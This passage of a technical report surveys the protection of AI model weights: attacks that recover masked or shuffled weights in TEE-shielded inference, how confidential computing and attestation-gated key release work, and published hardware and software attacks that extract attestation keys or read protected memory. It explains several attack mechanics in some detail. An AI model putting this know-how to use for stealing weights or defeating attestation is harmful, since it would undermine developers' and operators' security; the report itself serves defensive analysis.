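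LoRO and several other schemes replace their masks regularly so that an attacker can't accumulate observations of any one mask. Zhou and colleagues exploited this precaution. The weights stay the same when the masks change, so each change gives an observer another masked copy of the same matrix.

The attack first works out which columns correspond in two copies, each masked with its own $r$ secret columns. The attacker takes $k$ columns from each copy and counts the independent directions that all $2k$ columns span together. The count is $k+2r$ if both sets come from the same $k$ original columns, and one higher if one column in each set has no counterpart in the other. With $k=32$ and $r=2$, these counts are 36 and 37. The attacker swaps columns until the count reaches its minimum, and can then line up the remaining columns in the same way. Four copies in the same order are enough to calculate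 the low-rank masks and subtract them. Only the final steps, which restore the original order and lengths, use a public model and a small amount of labelled data.

Zhou and colleagues ran the attack against five published schemes, including LoRO and ArrowCloak. Across ten combinations of model and task, the stolen models averaged 90.3% to 90.6% accuracy, depending on the scheme. An attacker with the unprotected weights averaged 91.1%, and one without any weights averaged 62.5%. The researchers ran each combination only once, but the gap between the stolen models and those built without any weights is far too large to be due to chance.

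The proposed replacement makes each visible column a mixture of two original ones, and mixes the rows in the same way. Its overhead is about the same as ArrowCloak's, and it reduced the attack's average accuracy to 62.2%. For one small language model that judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack still reached 67%, compared with 51% for an attacker without the weights. ArrowCloak also did well against the attack its designers had in mind, but it was broken after about a year.

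### Noise from a fixed set

The attacks on ArrowCloak and LoRO mainly required watching the GPU, with few or no queries. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that depends on chosen inputs and also works when no related model is public.

They studied a system modelled on TransLinkGuard, a scheme that shuffles the weights. Before a large multiplication, the TEE adds random noise $m$ to a list of values $a$ and shuffles the result with a secret permutation that matches the shuffled weights. The GPU multiplies, and the TEE subtracts the effect of the noise, $mW$. Because calculating $mW$ for new noise every time would be slow, the TEE prepares a small set of noise lists, perhaps ten, and their effects in advance. For each run, it adds these together in new random proportions.

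The noise is different every time, but it is always a combination of the same ten lists. A small example with one list of three values shows how an adversary can exploit this. The adversary first sends in (0, 0, 0) and gets back pure noise, say (3, 6, 6), so all the noise must be a multiple of (1, 2, 2). Then it sends in (1, 0, 0) and gets back (5, 11, 10). Subtracting five times (1, 2, 2) leaves (0, 1, 0), so the shuffle moves the first position to the second. One more query for each remaining position reveals the rest of the shuffle.

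With ten noise lists, the adversary needs eleven or twelve queries of zeros to learn every direction the noise can take. With 50 lists, it would need only a little over 50. Once the adversary knows the permutation, it can unshuffle the weights and move on to the next layer.

Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, the model's 32 layers would take a little over three hours. They report that the attack scales to a model with 405 billion parameters. They ran the attacks on simulations of the protection schemes, so the times do not include any delays from attacking a deployed product. Their adversary is somewhat stronger than the privileged adversary, because it controls the GPU and can send the TEE any values it chooses during a run. Someone who could choose only prompts would have less control over those values.

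Using new noise for every run would stop the attack, but it made the system 37 to 55 times slower in tests on a server with Intel SGX. For a prompt of 128 tokens, the wait for the first word of the answer rose from 3.6 seconds to 187 seconds. The test software used only one processor thread, so better engineering might reduce the delay, but the TEE would still have to do a full-size multiplication for every layer it protects this way.

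Schemes of this kind all face the same trade-off between speed and secrecy. Wang, Guan and colleagues, who propose another such scheme in *SLIM* (2026), consider existing ones either secure but slow or fast but insecure. Sun, Bonde and colleagues write in *Obfuscation for Deep Neural Networks against Model Extraction* (2025) that the security of split and obfuscated models is still difficult to analyse systematically. For most published schemes, the only evidence of security is that they resisted the attacks their designers tried.

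These results may not apply to a leading company's model, for two reasons. First, the attacks that match columns need a public model that the private one was derived from, and none exists if the company trains from scratch and publishes nothing. An adversary might use an older stolen version instead, but nobody tested that. Second, the masking schemes exist mainly because older TEEs do not include a GPU. A company that runs its model on recent server GPUs with their own protected memory has less reason to mask weights.

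### Extraction from outputs alone

These experiments also show roughly what an attacker can achieve without seeing any weights. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, such an attacker trained the public model on labelled examples amounting to 1% of the original training set. The resulting model was 62.5% accurate on average, compared with 91.1% when the attacker had the weights as well as these examples. The gap varied widely between tasks. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT reached 46% without the weights and 85% with them, while the largest model reached 72% and 91%.

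These figures probably understate how much a patient adversary can learn from outputs. The researchers chose the 1% limit, and it wouldn't apply to an adversary who runs the model on its own hardware. Wang and colleagues consider a TEE unable to prevent this kind of copying, because it remains possible even when the model stays on its owner's server.

Outputs can also reveal some of a model's weights. A language model's last layer multiplies a list of $h$ internal values by a matrix to give a score for each of perhaps 100,000 possible tokens. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same $h$ columns, whatever the prompt. In 2024, Carlini and others used this fact to recover the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. They did this through the company's API for less than $20, but did not recover the earlier layers. An adversary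 with a memory trace can apply the same algebra to every layer whose inputs and outputs it can see.

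## Confidential computing: how it keeps the host out and what it costs

Confidential computing aims to stop the adversary from seeing the weights at all, whereas the masking schemes in the previous section disguise weights that the adversary can see. The program still decrypts the weights and multiplies by them as usual, but it does so inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that the machine's operator should be unable to read. This addresses the second premise of the argument against encryption at rest, that the adversary can see the memory where decryption happens.

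### Isolating a virtual machine

On current servers, the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine, as with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key that the hypervisor never receives. An encryption engine on the processor chip encrypts data as it leaves for the memory modules and decrypts it as it returns (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*).

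The weights are therefore in plaintext inside the processor, which computes with them, but an administrator who copies the machine's memory gets ciphertext. Unlike a copy of an obfuscated model, this copy won't run on another computer, because the key stays in the original processor. The hardware also disables breakpoints, traces and other debugging tools inside the TEE, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

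Disks and network cards can't read the protected memory either. To send them data, the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in a shared area of ordinary memory, called a staging buffer, where they can fetch it.

### Measuring the code

Isolation alone would not protect a developer from a hostile operator, who could set up a confidential virtual machine with software that sends the weights out. Before handing over the key, the developer needs to know which program is running.

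When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software it loads. The measurement changes if anyone alters the software. The hardware then uses a key that the operator can't read to sign an attestation containing the measurement.

The GPU needs an attestation of its own. Gu and colleagues traced the process on NVIDIA's H100:

1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU.
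2. At start-up, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign attestation reports.
3. A checking program in the confidential virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates from that second key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks NVIDIA's server whether any certificate has been revoked.
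4. The GPU sends a signed report containing 64 measurement records. The program compares them with the values NVIDIA publishes for approved firmware and drivers.

### Releasing the key

The encrypted weights can now go to the machine, but the key to them stays on a key server until the attestation passes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an exchange in which the program in the TEE first generates a temporary pair of keys, a public key $p$ and a private key $s$. The hardware includes $p$ in the attestation, so the server receives

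$$m,\quad p,\quad \mathrm{Sign}(m,p),$$

where $m$ is the measurement. If the signature is valid and $m$ is on the approved list, the server encrypts the weight key $K$ so that only the holder of $s$ can read it, and returns $\mathrm{Enc}_p(K)$.

The host carries these messages and can record them all, but it can't recover $K$ without $s$. If it replaces $p$ with a public key of its own, the signature no longer matches. If it runs a modified program that prints $K$, the measurement changes and the server doesn't send $K$. Unlike with an ordinary key server, $K$ ends up in memory that the host can't read.

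A developer who distrusts the cloud company has to run the key server somewhere else, because a company that runs the server could bypass its policy and use the key itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the server offline except when a service needs to load weights. The server's list of approved programs needs regular updates to remove versions with known flaws, because an attacker could start one of those versions and still pass attestation.

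Devices without a reliable internet connection can't depend on a key server, so Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, burned a key into fuses that only the TEE could read. The model can then start offline, but the developer can no longer withhold the key.

### Bringing in the GPU

A large model needs accelerators, which are separate devices from the processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two ways of including them.

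In one arrangement, the accelerator has its own TEE, with isolated memory, encryption and attestation. The key server may release the key directly to the accelerator, in which case the host only passes along ciphertext. Or a TEE on the processor may decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the accelerator.

In the other arrangement, the accelerator lacks such features, or the developer doesn't use them. The hardware or hypervisor instead reserves the accelerator for the processor's TEE. Data cross to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight".

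NVIDIA's protected mode uses two TEEs, one on the processor and one on the GPU. When the machine starts, the GPU and the driver in the virtual machine agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it. The virtual machine encrypts the weights with a session key and places them in a staging buffer. The GPU fetches them, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. A counter stops the host from resending an old message.

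A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from this region and from most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the register restrictions by reading the H100's entire 16 MB register space. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% in protected mode. Protected mode still left 1,042 locations readable, and NVIDIA has not published what they all do.

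Gu and colleagues also found that the link between processor and GPU still leaked some information. For example, control message headers were in plaintext, and the timing of large transfers depended on their size. An attacker could also alter some headers, which might cause the GPU to repeat or skip commands. The researchers did not report recovering weights this way, but they could not fully check the route that weights take because that part of NVIDIA's software is closed-source.

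Two later studies of newer GPUs provide indirect evidence that this route is encrypted. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, switched off the processor's fast AES instructions, and transfers slowed from 40.4 to 5.5 GB per second. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, observed the encryption library decrypting 8.44 GiB while the GPU sent back 8.25 GiB of data. Neither test rules out flaws in the encryption.

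### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

Hopper GPUs, including the H100, keep the weights in GPU memory as plaintext and use a firewall to control who can read them. Jain and colleagues explain that the GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model, and that encrypting its memory would slow each read too much.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Jain and colleagues say the memory is access-controlled but unencrypted. Yin and Wang say the same, based on Gu and colleagues' analysis of the older H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell's B100 added memory encryption, but its researchers had not been able to test one. Asad and Grunseid describe data as encrypted even in GPU memory, yet their detailed list of what the hardware encrypts includes only the links to and between GPUs. On balance, the evidence suggests that the memory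 is unencrypted and protected by access controls. Speed tests can't settle the question, because dedicated hardware might encrypt memory without slowing it noticeably.

StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that Vera Rubin, the newest generation, encrypts every bus. This encryption covers data moving between chips, not data stored in GPU memory. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain spanning 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them.

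A large model is often split across several GPUs, so the links between them matter too. Blackwell encrypts this traffic. Jain and colleagues say Hopper does as well, but *Confidential LLM Inference* describes its links as unprotected. Yin and Wang describe a mode that avoids the problem by giving one customer a whole group of connected GPUs.

A working firewall is enough to stop an adversary who observes memory through software or a device on the PCIe link. Encryption would also protect against someone who physically reads the memory. GPU memory is sealed in the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues consider probing it difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks. Ordinary server memory is on removable modules, which are much easier to reach.

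### Who must still be trusted

Confidential computing is meant to remove the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators from the list of parties who could read the weights. A developer still has to rely on several others:

- The chip makers, which are Intel or AMD for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU. Their hardware has to isolate memory and measure code correctly, and they have to keep their signing keys secret. Someone who stole a signing key could forge an attestation and receive the weight key on an unprotected machine.
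- The authors of the firmware. The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, but much of it is closed, so outsiders can't check it thoroughly.
- The attestation services. NVIDIA runs the servers that list revoked certificates and approved measurements. If those lists were wrong, a compromised GPU might pass.
- Whoever controls the key server, including anyone who can edit its policy.
- The authors of the approved code. An attestation shows which program is running, not whether it is safe. A bug in the program, or in a library such as PyTorch, could leak the weights from inside the TEE.
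- Whoever builds the approved program from its source code. An attacker in the build system could add malicious code before anyone measures the result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend builds that other parties can reproduce exactly and compare.
- Whoever has physical custody of the machine. The attestation identifies the chip and its software, but does not show who can open the case, and researchers have used physical access to extract keys.

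A TEE made by the cloud company gives weaker protection against that company. Amazon's Nitro System, for example, is meant to keep out Amazon's own staff. An outside firm reviewed that claim, but a developer worried about Amazon itself still has to trust Amazon's hardware.

Splitting a model across several GPUs can force the customer to trust part of the host. On Blackwell's B300 servers, software on the host configures the switches that carry traffic between GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a customer can't verify that software or the routes it sets. The traffic is encrypted, which should limit what a hostile operator could learn.

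### What the operator can still do

Confidential computing is designed to remove only one of the privileged adversary's three powers, the ability to view memory. The adversary can still read files but gets only ciphertext and the program's code, which is usually not secret.

The operator may still be able to choose the model's inputs. In one of the designs that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the cloud provider decrypts users' requests and forwards them to the TEE, so it can easily add its own. In the other, users encrypt their requests so that only the TEE can read them. This protects the users' text, but an operator may still be able to sign up as a user. An operator who can send requests in either design can collect the outputs and use them to train an imitation of the model.

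A developer could make the program answer only requests that the developer has signed. An adversary could delete the signature check from ordinary software, but in a TEE that would change the measurement, and the key server would withhold the key. A limit on the number of requests is harder to enforce, because restarting the virtual machine could reset a counter held in its memory. But the virtual machine must request the key again after each restart, and the key server can record or refuse that request.

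Confidential computing protects secrecy and aims to detect tampering, but it does not stop the operator from shutting the service down at any time.

### Measured overhead

NVIDIA advertises that confidential computing delivers "up to 98%" of the performance of an unprotected system. NVIDIA's own test on B300 GPUs used a model with 397 billion parameters, two prompt lengths and seven levels of load. Throughput, measured in tokens produced per second, fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, with an average drop of about 4%. Only two of the 14 results reached the advertised 98%.

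Outside measurements range more widely. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Both companies have a commercial interest in confidential computing. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested the older H100 on Google's cloud for Anonym, a part of Mozilla.

| Measured by | GPU | Workload | Throughput lost |
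|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | One large model | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Running models, tuned software | About 1% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Running models, standard software | 30% to 40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10% to 13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Running models, several types | 1.1% to 27.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Two models at a fixed request rate | 15% and 17.5% |

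The Mozilla team reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference in throughput by the protected system's throughput. The losses in the table are relative to the unprotected system's throughput, as in the other studies. In the same Mozilla test, users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token.

The delays in confidential computing come mainly from communication between the processor and the GPU, which is why the results depend so much on the software. In Yin and Wang's tests, matrix multiplication itself ran at 99.8% of its normal speed.

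The processor has to send the GPU an encrypted command for each piece of work. Asad and Grunseid found that this increased the time per command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In their simulation of one language model step, which needed about 181 commands, protection increased the time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they grouped all the commands into a single submission, the step took 2.6 milliseconds with protection and 2.5 without.

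Copying data causes further delays. Serving software often prepares the next step while it copies the results of the last one. In NVIDIA's protected mode, copies within a program largely have to wait for one another, so trying to overlap them only adds work. When Yin and Wang turned overlapping off for one 27-billion-parameter model, protected throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. They put the remaining slowdown at about 1%, compared with an unprotected server that also had overlapping turned off. But the best unprotected result was 4,522 tokens per second, so an operator who switched to protected mode would still lose about 9% of throughput.

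Loading a model can also be much slower. With the standard loader, loading a 120-billion-parameter model onto a protected B300 took 287 seconds. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by sending the weights through several protected channels in parallel. Their main results come from single runs, so they are better evidence for large effects like these than for differences of a few per cent.

Protecting a running model on current hardware seems to reduce throughput by between 1% and 10% for a company that can tune its software. An untuned system may lose a quarter or more. Making up for even a 15% loss takes only about 18% more hardware, which is small compared with the slowdowns of masking schemes that use fresh noise for every run.

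### The Weight Custody Manifest

Developers increasingly get requests to run their models on a customer's own hardware. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest, described in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). The developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets them.

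The exchange resembles the key release described above but adds a safeguard against replayed attestations. The protected program first requests a single-use challenge from a key server. The attestation from the processor, and from the GPU if the developer requires one, ties together the challenge, the program's measurement and a temporary key. The server checks the certificates, signatures and revocation lists before it encrypts the weight key for that program. The developer can later withdraw access if the conditions change.

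OPAQUE reports having tried the exchange on real hardware, including an H100 GPU and cloud servers with AMD and Intel processors. But the public demonstration runs the key server and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 tests also uses made-up certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing it shows that the protocol's logic works as written, but not that any particular machine can protect a model, so a developer would have to test the actual hardware separately.

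The standard also depends on the chips keeping their signing keys secret. If an attacker extracts a key from a genuine chip, the key server can't distinguish the attacker's signature from the chip's own. It would then release the weight key to a machine whose memory the attacker can read.

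## Experiments against confidential computing

Confidential computing lets a developer send the weight key to a remote machine because a chip in that machine signs a statement about the software the machine is running. In October 2025, researchers extracted a signing key from an Intel server whose security status was fully up to date. Over the following year, others broke into protected virtual machines with a cheaper device, with software alone, and by redirecting network connections. A technician can open a server to attack it, but an intruder working from abroad is usually limited to software.

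### Recording memory traffic: TEE.fail

An interposer is a circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and records or alters the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built one for DDR5, the memory in current servers, for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

The interposer records only ciphertext, but the encryption is deterministic. For a 16-byte block of data $p$ at address $a$, it has the form

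$$c=E_K(p\oplus t_a)\oplus t_a,$$

where $E_K$ is AES with the memory key and $t_a$ depends only on the address and a secret key. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. If a program keeps a yes-or-no answer at a fixed address, an observer can see each time the answer changes, and learning one answer reveals all the others.

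Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), describes the method as building a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext for "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values. A signing key has far too many possible values for that, but programs process secrets in small pieces. To make a signature, the program picks a one-time secret number $k$, splits it into pieces of $w$ bits and uses each piece to select one of $2^w$ entries in a table. With $w=4$, each lookup has only 16 possible results. Chuang and colleagues learned $k$ piece by piece by matching the ciphertexts they recorded to table entries.

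One signature is enough. In the standard elliptic-curve scheme, a signature on a message with hash $h$ is a pair of numbers $r$ and $s$ with

$$s=k^{-1}(h+rd)\bmod n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=r^{-1}(sk-h)\bmod n,$$

where $d$ is the signing key and $n$ is a public constant. Anyone who sees the message and signature knows everything on the right except $k$.

The researchers also needed control of the server's operating system so that they could steer the data they wanted through the one memory channel their interposer could monitor. Intel's protections require at least eight memory modules, which have 16 channels between them. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the whole procedure as a three-minute attack.

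Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a memory-bus attack on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Zen 5 has an option called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a protected virtual machine's encrypted memory but doesn't affect a device on the memory bus. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a protected AMD virtual machine, even though OpenSSL's signing code was written so that its timing would not depend on the key.

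Model weights are a much harder target for this method. A 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, which together have $2^{128}$ possible values, too many for anyone to compile into a dictionary. The weights also stay the same while the model runs, so an observer sees only one ciphertext at each address and has nothing to compare it with.

### What a stolen attestation key is worth

An attacker who steals an attestation key can obtain secrets from any server that trusts the key, including secrets created after the theft, whereas a stolen disk-encryption key exposes only one disk.

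In the key release described in the previous section, the server checks a signed report containing the software's measurement $m$ and a temporary public key $p$, then encrypts the weight key $K$ with $p$. A thief with the attestation key can copy an approved measurement, generate a new public key $p'$ and private key $s'$, and sign $(m,p')$. This report passes all the checks, so the server sends back $\mathrm{Enc}_{p'}(K)$, which the thief decrypts with $s'$ on an ordinary computer.

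Intel certifies a key for each machine, and that key is used to certify the keys that sign individual reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted one of these machine keys, and with it they could sign any report for SGX or TDX, Intel's two kinds of TEE, without using either. Intel could revoke the key if it learned of the theft, but nothing in a forged report would reveal the theft.

The theft also undermines key release for GPUs, although Chuang and colleagues did not steal an NVIDIA key. An NVIDIA attestation shows that a genuine GPU somewhere is in protected mode, so a remote customer relies on software in the processor's TEE to confirm that the GPU is attached to the machine. Once the researchers could forge the processor's attestation, they could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They ran two applications this way, including a front end for a language model, and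 both passed NVIDIA's attestation without any TEE protection.

A developer who followed the usual procedure would therefore have sent the weight key to an unprotected machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that encrypts the key directly to the GPU. This should be more resistant, because a forged processor report doesn't reveal the GPU's private key, but nobody has tested it against this attack.

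### Returning old data: DDRop

TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, whereas *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) changes what memory contains by dropping some writes. The parts for the interposer cost the researchers $159 per system when they built ten, excluding labour and development. They have published the designs, so others need not repeat the development work.

The encryption fails to guarantee freshness, the property that reading an address returns the latest data written there. The processor decrypts a block using the key, the address and the ciphertext. Suppose a program writes 5 to an address and later writes 8. If the interposer discards the second write, the memory still holds the ciphertext of 5, which decrypts correctly, so the processor uses 5 instead of 8.

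AMD designed SEV-SNP to prevent a malicious hypervisor from replaying old data. It controls which software may write to each page of memory, but it can't control a device on the memory bus. Intel's older SGX for personal computers did protect against replay, but covered at most 512 MB. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this protection, along with non-deterministic encryption, so that SGX on servers could cover up to 1 TB.

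De Meulemeester and colleagues got their strongest results on Intel's TDX. Before TDX uses a new page table, which maps a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory, its firmware fills the table with empty entries. The researchers discarded those writes, which left entries they had chosen in place. Their virtual machine could then reach any physical address.

In TDX's default mode, they used this access to corrupt the settings of another customer's protected machine. The altered settings decrypted to random values, so each attempt had a 50% chance of switching on debug mode. At least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. With debug mode on, the hypervisor could copy the machine's memory in plaintext and then restore the original settings. The victim's attestation status did not change.

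TDX also has an optional mode whose stronger integrity checks prevent one customer's machine from tampering with another's. With this mode enabled, De Meulemeester and colleagues could still change the recorded measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves. The genuine processor then signed a report describing their modified machine as the trusted one. A key server would release weights to this machine even though nobody had stolen a signing key.

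The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The attacker needs control of the host's software and brief physical access to install the board, and can then work remotely.

DDRop is also harder to notice than earlier attacks. TEE.fail had to slow down the memory bus to suit its second-hand equipment, while DDRop runs at full speed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that earlier devices that altered memory contents, such as Battering RAM, worked only with older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM's interposer could behave normally at first and then become malicious "with just a flip of a switch", so an inspection that only tests whether memory works would miss it.

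### Control of the host's software

Several attacks published in 2026 require only control of the host's software, so they are available to an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor but can't install a circuit board. All of these attacks target AMD's SEV-SNP. That doesn't show that Intel's TDX is safe from software attacks, because many of the published attacks come from the same ETH Zurich researchers, who repeatedly targeted one part of AMD's design.

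*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) exploited a feature that speeds up access to the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps temporary data and its place in the code. A host that could not read the protected machine's memory could still use an undocumented control setting to shift the machine's stack pointer, which made the program inside use the wrong data or jump to the wrong instruction.

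Interference was enough to reveal a key. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that one faulty signature gave the researchers a 2,048-bit RSA private key. A long-known weakness of RSA shows how this can happen. The public number $N$ is the product of two secret primes, $p$ and $q$, and a correct signature $s$ on $m$ satisfies $s^e\equiv m \pmod N$ for a public exponent $e$. Programs often save time by computing the signature separately for each prime. If an error affects only the part for $q$, the faulty signature $s'$ is still correct for $p$, and

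$$\gcd\big((s')^e-m,\;N\big)=p.$$

Anyone who finds one prime can compute the other and then the whole private key. The researchers also got past password prompts and ran code in the protected machine's kernel.

The ETH Zurich attacks interfere with SEV-SNP while it starts up. A security processor on the AMD chip fills in a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory and who may change it. A host that can corrupt this table can remove the protections that depend on it. *RMPocalypse* had shown in 2025 that overwriting eight bytes at the right moment compromised the whole table.

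Two attacks let the host read and write a protected machine's memory. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) misconfigured the network that carries data between parts of the chip, so the security processor finished its work without setting up the protections properly. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) changed a different setting, so the security processor and the main processor disagreed about what memory contained.

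*Mior* (2026) describes another attack on the chip's internal routing, which sent the security processor's writes to a graphics card instead of main memory. The card could return the expected values if the security processor checked the writes, so start-up finished without an error while part of the real table stayed empty. The host then switched on debugging for a protected machine and read its memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that this worked in all 1,000 attempts. The attack requires control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. *Mior* notes that AMD's own threat model treats that firmware as untrusted.

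*SKYFALL* describes a leak from the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. To find data quickly, the processor predicts their location in the cache from a short hash of the address. Two different addresses can have the same hash, so a privileged program reading its own data can briefly receive traces of someone else's. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. The equivalent key for an encrypted model would decrypt its weight file.

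| Attack | Hardware | What the researchers obtained | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Zen 1 to Zen 5 affected | An RSA key, access without a password, control of the guest's operating system | Microcode in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | EPYC server processors | Access to protected memory, forged attestations | Firmware fix |
| Mior | One EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Access to protected memory, forged attestations | Firmware dated August 2026; update for server makers planned for December |
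| Skyfall | EPYC server processors | Register contents, a disk-encryption key | Microcode dated August 2026; update for server makers planned for November |

AMD rated StackWarp medium severity, 4.6 out of 10, and described it as a flaw that attackers with administrator privileges can exploit. Severity scores are usually lower when an attack requires such privileges. A hostile cloud operator already has them, so the score understates the risk for a developer who wants protection from the operator.

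### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

A client can verify a genuine attestation and still send its data to a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarises work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard protocol for encrypted connections. An attacker on the network can relay a legitimate server's attestation while diverting the connection to a compromised machine.

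The attestation shows what software a machine is running, but not that the machine is the one the client meant to reach. Sardar's team tested seven ways of cryptographically tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, a confidential-computing product from Edgeless Systems. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks. (CVE-2026-100835)* (2026) rates the Contrast vulnerability as critical.

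Relaying a report would not by itself give an attacker the weight key in the exchange described earlier, because only the genuine machine can decrypt the server's reply. The danger is greater if the developer sends the weights or their key over the connection and relies on the attestation to identify the other end. It is also greater if the attacker has extracted the private key from one approved machine, because connections intended for other machines could then reach that one.

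Users' text may be more exposed than weights. A developer loads a model occasionally and can restrict the transfer to a short list of machines, but a public service accepts new connections from users all the time.

### From keys and control to weights

The attacks described so far gave researchers keys, forged attestations or access to a protected machine's memory, but not a copy of a model. HyperTheft, which Yuan and others published in 2024, targeted the weights of neural networks running inside TEEs, using only the ciphertexts visible to the host.

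HyperTheft avoids the difficulty of building a dictionary for weights by using the values that change as a model runs. Many networks replace every negative result with zero. Eight neighbouring 16-bit zeros fill a block that has the same ciphertext each time it appears at that address. An observer can learn to recognise these repetitions without decrypting anything. Their pattern depends on the weights, so it reveals some information about them.

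Yuan and others trained a separate neural network to turn these records into weights for a model that behaves like the original, though the weights are not exactly the same. They tested models far smaller than today's large language models, and the attack requires reading ciphertext. AMD's ciphertext hiding should stop the hypervisor from doing that, but an interposer could still record the ciphertext, as Chuang and colleagues showed.

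For a large model, stealing a key or reading the protected machine's memory seems more practical than working backwards from ciphertext. If the processor's TEE re-encrypts the weights for the GPU, its memory temporarily holds the weight key, the session keys it shares with the GPU and at least some of the weights. A host that can read this memory could take the weight key and decrypt the stored file, as could an adversary who watches the memory of an unprotected server.

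This last step is an inference, because the researchers did not report doing it on a running AI service, but it requires no new break in the hardware. A DDR5 interposer would still not reach the GPU's own sealed memory.

### What memory addresses reveal

Memory encryption hides values but generally leaves addresses visible. An attacker with an interposer can see which parts of memory the processor reads, and one who controls the hypervisor can often see which pages a virtual machine uses.

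Suppose someone runs Llama 3 8B on an ordinary processor with encrypted memory and two bytes per weight. As the model generates each token, the observer sees the processor read an 8 KiB list and then a continuous region of 112 MiB. The list holds 4,096 values, and the region holds about 58.7 million weights. Dividing the number of weights by the number of values gives 14,336, so the region is probably a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs. This sequence of reads occurs 32 times per token, once for each of the model's layers.

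Hua, Zhang and Suh showed in 2018 that an accelerator's memory accesses can reveal a neural network's structure even when the data are encrypted. They fed inputs to an accelerator running image-recognition networks and inferred the structure from its memory accesses. When the accelerator skipped zeros to save time, the accesses also revealed something about the weights.

Skipping zeros can reveal the ratio of a unit's weight to its bias. Suppose a unit outputs $\max(0,wx+b)$, with weight $w$ and bias $b$, and the accelerator writes the output to memory only if it isn't zero. An adversary who gradually changes the input $x$ can see when the writes begin. If they begin at $x=0.5$, then $0.5w+b=0$, so the adversary learns that $w=-2b$ without seeing either number.

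Most language models don't leak their weights in this way, because the processor reads nearly the same matrices in the same order for every token. The memory addresses mainly reveal the architecture, which an adversary may already know from an unencrypted file header. Users' text can leak, however, because a model begins by looking up a row of numbers for each token. In this example, each row takes up 8 KiB, or two standard memory pages. An observer who knew the order of the table and saw which row the processor read would know the token.

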